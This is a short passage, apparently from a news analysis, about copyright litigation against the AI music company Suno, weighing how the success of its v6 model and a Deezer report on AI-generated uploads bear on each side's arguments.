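The success of v6 could help either side. Suno calls v6 its best model yet, and Brody says that much of what makes a model better isn't the training data. Justice can ask why, in that case, Suno needed to copy tens of millions of songs without permission. Suno can cite v6 to support its argument that licensed models would compete with musicians just as much. According to PayAuthors, the labels' second suit cites a Deezer report that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads in July 2026. That was before v6 launched, so comparable later figures would help test Suno's argument.
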